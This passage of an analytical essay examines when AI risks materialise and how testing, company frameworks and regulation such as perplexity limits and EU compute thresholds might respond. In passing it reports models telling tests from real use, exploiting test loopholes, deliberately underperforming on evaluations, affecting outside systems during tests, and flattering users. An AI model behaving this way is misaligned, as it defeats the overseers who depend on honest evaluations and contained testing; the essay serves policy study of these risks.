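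In an open letter in August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, gave a similar warning. They said that AI was making sophisticated cyberattacks cheaper and more accessible, and that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter is a forecast by companies close to the technology, some of which sell security products, and it does not measure how many new attackers there are.

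Post-training probably also contributed to the danger. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's security skills to its strength in reasoning and agentic coding, which developers improve with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked. The training that made coding agents popular may therefore also have made them better at finding security flaws. If so, post-training brought the risk forward by raising peak capability, and the risk would have existed even if few people had adopted the agents.

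The defender can also point out that laboratories use their own models early and heavily. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement, after a 24-hour review to check that it was unlikely to damage internal systems. When Anthropic looked for more cases like its four serious incidents, it searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from tests and training. If tests and training count as use, a model can be used heavily before it has any customers.

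The earlier expression for expected harm covers the incidents at Anthropic if it includes internal use, with each test run counted as a use. Even so, wide use does not determine when harm occurs, because a few researchers or a few dozen test runs can be enough to cause it.

### How much models help people without expertise

The reply is strongest if models let people with little training do what once required an expert. In a controlled trial described in its Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise to write a demanding laboratory protocol relevant to biological weapons. Graders checked for 18 flaws, any of which would have made the procedure fail.

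Biologists with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures, significantly fewer than a control group that had only the internet. Those with the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, and those with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The group with the newer Opus model did worse, which suggests that the results are noisy. The groups had between six and 12 people, and some had more days to finish than others. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and Anthropic notes that carrying one out would be difficult even for experts.

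Mythos Preview also attempted the protocol by itself five times and averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as when biologists used it. The trial therefore detected little benefit from the biologists' knowledge on this written task. If that is generally true, a person's skill may come to matter less for planning and more for practical work, which a chatbot cannot do for them.

In a second trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario. Expert graders judged none of the plans to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In some cases the model elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea instead of challenging it. Specialists, by contrast, could consistently produce largely feasible plans. Anthropic concluded that the model mostly multiplies abilities people already have.

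All the participants in these trials were trained biologists, so the results don't show how much a true novice would gain. The earlier experiments on ordinary tasks give mixed evidence on this. Better models helped weaker translators most, but medical chatbots did little to help the public.

Specialists who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped users most in the areas they knew least about. One of them cautioned that people may not notice mistakes outside their own field. This is plausible because the public had similar difficulty judging medical suggestions. Anthropic says it is hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with only basic technical training produce known weapons, so it applies strong safeguards.

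Models will probably reduce the skill needed for cyberattacks sooner than the skill needed for biological attacks. An agent can run a program, see that it has failed and try again, so its user does not have to recognise the mistake. Laboratory work does not give such immediate feedback, and it requires materials, equipment and hands-on experience.

### Openly released weights

Some developers publish a model's weights (its parameters) for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor them or withdraw the model. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but if it had published the weights, it could not have withdrawn copies that people had already downloaded.

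Other people can post-train an open model after its release. They might train it for medicine or a local language, but they could also remove its refusals or train it for a harmful task. METR's tests of GPT-4 before and after post-training showed that the gains can be large. A model that seems safe at release could therefore become more dangerous later, even if its developer does nothing more.

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to improvements made after a developer's standard training, such as scaffolds, training for a narrow purpose, or more computing power for each answer. These improvements are cheap, and once someone knows how to build an effective scaffold, the method can spread freely. Extra computing power can also narrow the gap between open and closed models. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several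 prominent benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

An attacker could therefore run a somewhat weaker open model for longer instead of trying to get around a closed model's safeguards. It is uncertain how well this would work, because success on selected benchmarks may not carry over to a difficult attack. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most systems built on leading models do not meaningfully extend what AI can do. Many of them work at Google DeepMind, which sells closed models, but they also point out that closed models do not prevent misuse. In autumn 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code.

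Open weights can also help defenders, who can adapt a model to their own systems without applying to a developer for access. The overall effect on risk is therefore hard to predict. But the risk of someone misusing an open model depends much more on its release than on its popularity, because even if only a few hundred people use it, one of them could be dangerous.

### Which date matters for each risk

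The last of the four dates is when harm occurs. The table gives whichever of the other three dates is likely to be the best guide to it.

| Type of risk | What it mainly grows with | Date that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, emotional dependence and other harms to ordinary users | Number of users | Wide use |
| Costly mistakes by agents in firms | Authority, then number of users | Wide use, though early adopters face the risk sooner |
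| Gradual loss of human control over important decisions | Authority and number of users | Wide use |
| Unintended actions during a developer's tests and internal use | Authority and peak capability | When the capability exists |
| Discoveries that weaken shared protections, such as cryptography | Peak capability | When the capability exists |
| Misuse of a closed model by skilled attackers | Peak capability | Release, or theft if that comes first |
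| Misuse of a closed model by people with little skill | Peak capability and usability | Release of a version that is easy to use and has weak safeguards |
| Misuse of an open model | Peak capability, including gains from later post-training | Release of the weights, with risk that can keep growing afterwards |

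## What the timing of use means for testing and regulation

If many risks arrive with use, one response would be to hold back the work that makes models easy to use. Christiano argued against this in his essay on preference learning because he thought it would create a capability overhang, in which people underestimate AI for longer. He expected this to slow progress for a while, but to make change faster and more abrupt once people realised their mistake.

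He argued similarly that if developers spend less on training now, they can scale up faster later, because going from $1 billion to $10 billion is easier than going from $10 billion to $100 billion. He also expected most effective safety work to happen once researchers could study systems close to being dangerous, so extra time early on would help relatively little. He thought these effects together cancel most of the benefit of slowing down.

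In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) answer this kind of objection about limits on training. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained. That faster progress may also never come, if the limits last or are lifted gradually. They consider current security and methods of controlling AI inadequate, and society unready for AI that improves itself, so they see much useful work to do in the time gained.

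### When delay pays

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that holding back usable models delays public awareness by x weeks and dangerous AI by y weeks. A week of preparation is worth a before people have used good models and b afterwards. Society then gains x weeks worth a each and loses x − y weeks worth b each, so the delay pays if:

a/b > 1 − y/x

For ChatGPT, x is about 15 weeks and y is 1 to 4 weeks on Christiano's account. Delaying its release would then have been worthwhile only if a week of preparation before the release was worth at least 73% to 93% as much as a week after it, depending on y. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks for y lowers that requirement to 47% or less. At 16 weeks, any useful preparation would have justified the delay.

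Christiano's argument therefore works only if raw capability keeps growing while usability is held back, and if people prepare much better once they have seen what AI can do. The case for delay works only if dangerous systems also arrive later, and if researchers and governments use the time instead of waiting for a product that alarms them. Nobody has measured a or b. The formula also leaves out the harm that ordinary users avoid during the delay and the extra difficulty of absorbing several years of change at once.

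### What a test before release can miss

An overhang also complicates safety testing, because a developer can test a model only with the tools and methods it has at the time. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release testing has also become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

Goemans and colleagues examine what this means for "model-level governance", their term for rules and safeguards based on what a particular model can do. They divide the improvements that such rules tend to miss into three kinds, none of which comes from pre-training or a developer's standard post-training.

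*Inference gain* comes from using more computing power when a model runs. For example, a technique called recursive self-aggregation let a Qwen model with four billion parameters perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

*Systems gain* comes from scaffolds, tools and further training for a narrow purpose. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its type to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software.

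*Asset gain* comes from combining a model with something its developer does not have, such as classified data, specialised hardware or a government's expertise in nuclear physics. Few organisations hold such assets, but because the assets are secret, the possible gain is very hard to estimate.

Other changes could make tests go out of date faster. A model that kept learning after release might lose its safety training. If one model became dominant, a subtle flaw in it would appear everywhere at once. Agents trading in the same financial market could set off a chain of failures that no test of a single model would reveal. The last two dangers grow with use, as the safety claim predicts.

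Goemans and colleagues identify three ways model-level rules can fail. A developer may not find out what its model can do (elicitation failure), or may find a dangerous ability and be unable to make it safe (mitigation failure). The expected harm from missing an ability may also rise (overhang cost). More time for testing helps with elicitation failure, but it doesn't help a developer that already knows about a danger and has no adequate safeguard.

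### Is the base model still the main limit?

One objection is that scaffolds and extra computing power can achieve only what the base model allows. Big Sleep and many other striking examples used models at or near the frontier. If weaker models cannot do much harm however people equip them, regulators could concentrate on the few companies that train the strongest ones. METR's attempt to improve GPT-4 from outside added only 8 percentage points, which gives this view some support.

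Goemans and colleagues reply that more people can achieve dangerous results as widely available models improve, even if frontier models remain the most capable. This is convincing for dangerous tasks that today's best models can already do, since cheaper models will probably be able to do them too. It is less convincing for tasks that no model can do yet, which may still require a better base model. The objection therefore supports testing frontier models first, but not testing them only once.

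They first propose that a developer test what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for the absolute limit of its abilities. The developer can also share testing methods with other developers and governments, watch public leaderboards and code repositories for new techniques, and retest models already in use.

Rules could also cover people and organisations other than model developers. A company whose product is much more capable than the model it is built on could be responsible for testing the product. Agents could carry unique identifiers and have limited access to data and tools. Cloud providers could look for unusual patterns of computing that suggest misuse, and companies that make DNA to order could screen requests for dangerous sequences.

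These additions also have weaknesses. Rules about a company's internal procedures do little about open models that anyone can run, and cloud monitoring faces serious privacy and commercial obstacles. Goemans and colleagues think governments should prepare their proposals before testing of models alone has clearly failed, though they do not claim that all of them are ready to use.

### Leaving a margin for later gains

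A safety margin makes some allowance for improvements that come after a test. The developer adds the expected improvement to today's score and acts as if the model had already reached the total:

measured score + expected gain per month × months until the next test

More frequent tests permit a smaller safety margin, provided the developer can still restrict the model after a bad result. In an invented example, a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on some test. It scores 45 today, and better tools and prompts are likely to add 2 points a month. If the developer retests after three months, it must allow for a rise of 6 points to 51, which is acceptable, but if it waits a year, it must allow for a rise of 24 points to 69, which is above the danger threshold.

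A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot do that. Its margin would have to cover everything others might add for as long as people use the model. The same applies to a closed model if someone steals its weights.

The expected gain is the hardest number to obtain. Goemans and colleagues think forecasts are most promising for inference gain, where researchers have found fairly regular trends. Gains from scaffolds are less predictable, and even the present size of asset gains is hard to establish. A margin also gives no protection if the model recognised the test and did worse on purpose, because the starting score is wrong. A larger margin reduces the risk but holds back more harmless models.

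### Company frameworks and EU rules on modified models

Companies rely heavily on judgement. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models in 2025, though most such initiatives remain voluntary. When developers test a model, they usually try to anticipate the scaffolds and tools it may later be used with. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also invested in forecasting, but Goemans and colleagues think it is still difficult to base important safety decisions on the forecasts.

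The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models includes monitoring after release, which can pick up some gains that tests miss. Separate provisions cover people who modify someone else's model. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) explains that fine-tuning may give the modifier obligations like those of the original provider. The European Commission's guidelines set a threshold for this at one-third of the compute used for the original training.

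That threshold is very high compared with the compute that useful modifications need. If a model took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, a modifier could use almost 10²⁵ more without reaching it. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed used less than 1% of the original training compute.

Afdideh and colleagues cite Hacker and Holweg's criticism that the threshold may miss changes that need almost no compute. Examples include knowledge editing, which changes particular facts stored in a model, and activation steering, which alters its internal signals as it runs. A low threshold, however, would burden thousands of firms that only want a chatbot to know their returns policy. A rule based on a change's purpose and effects would match the danger better than one based on compute, but it would be harder to enforce.

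The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers specify some changes to a model in advance. This suits a developer that plans its own updates, but would be little help when other people modify an open model. Afdideh and colleagues report that, even for medical devices, audits found that submissions often lacked the technical details needed to evaluate a change.

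### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how to measure AI progress if companies agreed to limit it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pre-training. He argued that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a predictor on a very large amount of data.

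If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a lower loss means better prediction. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code, and that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Between those two points, the geometric average of the probability given to the correct token rose only from 37% to 47%. Choosing a limit is hard because nobody knows in advance what a model will be able to do after the next small drop in loss.

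Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross a limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman gave the broader reason for limits, which is to restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

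A threshold could stop a company that failed to show adequate safeguards. Stephen Downes (2026), commenting on *People must remain in control of the future*, called such a threshold a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which seems too dismissive. But someone has to decide whether the safeguards are adequate, and The Rupture Brief notes that the essay names no outside verifier.

### Kaplan's reply

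Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, such as the improvement from GPT-4o to o3. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) points out that a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, because GPT-4.5 had a lower loss.

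A company could also easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might find it harder to judge an unusual training objective or a new way of dividing text into tokens.

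Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This shows that reinforcement learning can go wrong, but not that more of it would be worse than training a much stronger base model.

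According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity ignores advances outside pre-training. He also acknowledged that companies are hard to compare, that perplexity is only weakly connected to practical safety tests, and that it is uncertain how low perplexity can go. The disagreement is therefore more about how companies would behave if perplexity became a limit than about what it measures.

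### How much a limit would slow progress

OpenAI's history suggests that a limit on perplexity could leave a lot of progress unrestricted. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that pre-training performance barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set near GPT-4's level would have held back few of the models OpenAI released in that time, even though reasoning models made large advances. However, the test used only a small amount of text, and a change in how OpenAI divided text into tokens could partly explain why performance changed so little.

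A limit could still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). At that rate, a normal year's improvement would take about 23 months (range 16 to 34).

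Ivanov treats this as the most a limit could achieve, and is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Companies unable to improve pre-training would probably spend more on post-training, so progress might slow less than the historical figures suggest. But Shen and colleagues found that better base models gained more from reinforcement learning, so holding the base model fixed could make post-training less productive too.

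Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then probably build smarter successors despite the limit. They also expect companies to keep discovering better pre-training methods without using them, as Lorica notes Anthropic does too. If a company abandoned the agreement, or someone stole its methods, progress could catch up quickly. This is Christiano's overhang argument applied to unused research rather than unused capability.

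They nevertheless support a perplexity limit, preferably with an independent judge and restrictions on accumulating unused methods. They think an incomplete standard could be a starting point for better ones. Kaplan would also track overall capability after training, the ability to avoid monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover more of what makes a model dangerous, but most require new tests whenever post-training changes the model, and those tests have the weaknesses already described.

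### Choosing what triggers a rule

A perplexity limit applies during training. Regulators could instead have a rule take effect when a developer starts using a model internally, when it releases the model, or when use reaches a certain level. A rule works only if it takes effect early enough for people to respond before the harm occurs.

| Trigger | Risks it can address in time | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
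| Training reaches a limit on compute or loss | Dangerous discoveries and unintended actions inside laboratories, and later misuse | Gains from reinforcement learning, scaffolds and cheap modifications |
| Internal use begins | Unintended actions by agents working for the developer, and discoveries made during that work | Harm during earlier training and tests |
| Release of a model or its weights | Misuse by outsiders | Harm before release, and abilities that others add later |
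| Number of users or authority reaches a threshold | Harm to ordinary users, costly mistakes by agents and gradual loss of human control | Attacks by a few skilled people, and harm during very rapid adoption |

A trigger during training gives the earliest warning but the least information, because nobody has seen what the finished model does. It is most useful for risks that grow with peak capability. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in cryptography with unreleased models, so a rule that took effect at release would have come too late to affect those discoveries.

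Rules for internal use could require a review before a developer's staff give a model important work. Anthropic spent 24 hours on such a review for Claude Mythos Preview. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a longer wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one, and Kaplan thinks his suggested measures could support such a wait. But several of Anthropic's models affected outside systems during tests, so tests need secure isolation before any review of internal use begins. Outside inspectors would also need access, because the public cannot see when internal use starts.

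Release is the natural time to require safeguards against misuse, and the last chance to do so if the developer plans to publish the weights. The developer of a closed model can add restrictions later, which makes continued monitoring much more valuable.

Thresholds based on use spare small services and apply most strongly where many people could suffer harm, but they can be too slow. ChatGPT reached mass adoption in about two months, so a requirement that took six months to meet would have come too late even if the first user had triggered it. A count of users would also miss a single firm that gave an agent control of its payments, so the trigger for agents should include the authority people give them.

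OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, shows why a change to a popular model may need to trigger its own testing. A compute threshold, or a rule that applied only to new base models, would probably have missed the update because it came from a change in post-training. A rule that treated every significant post-training change to a widely used product as a new release would have required a test, but the test would have helped only if it measured sycophancy.
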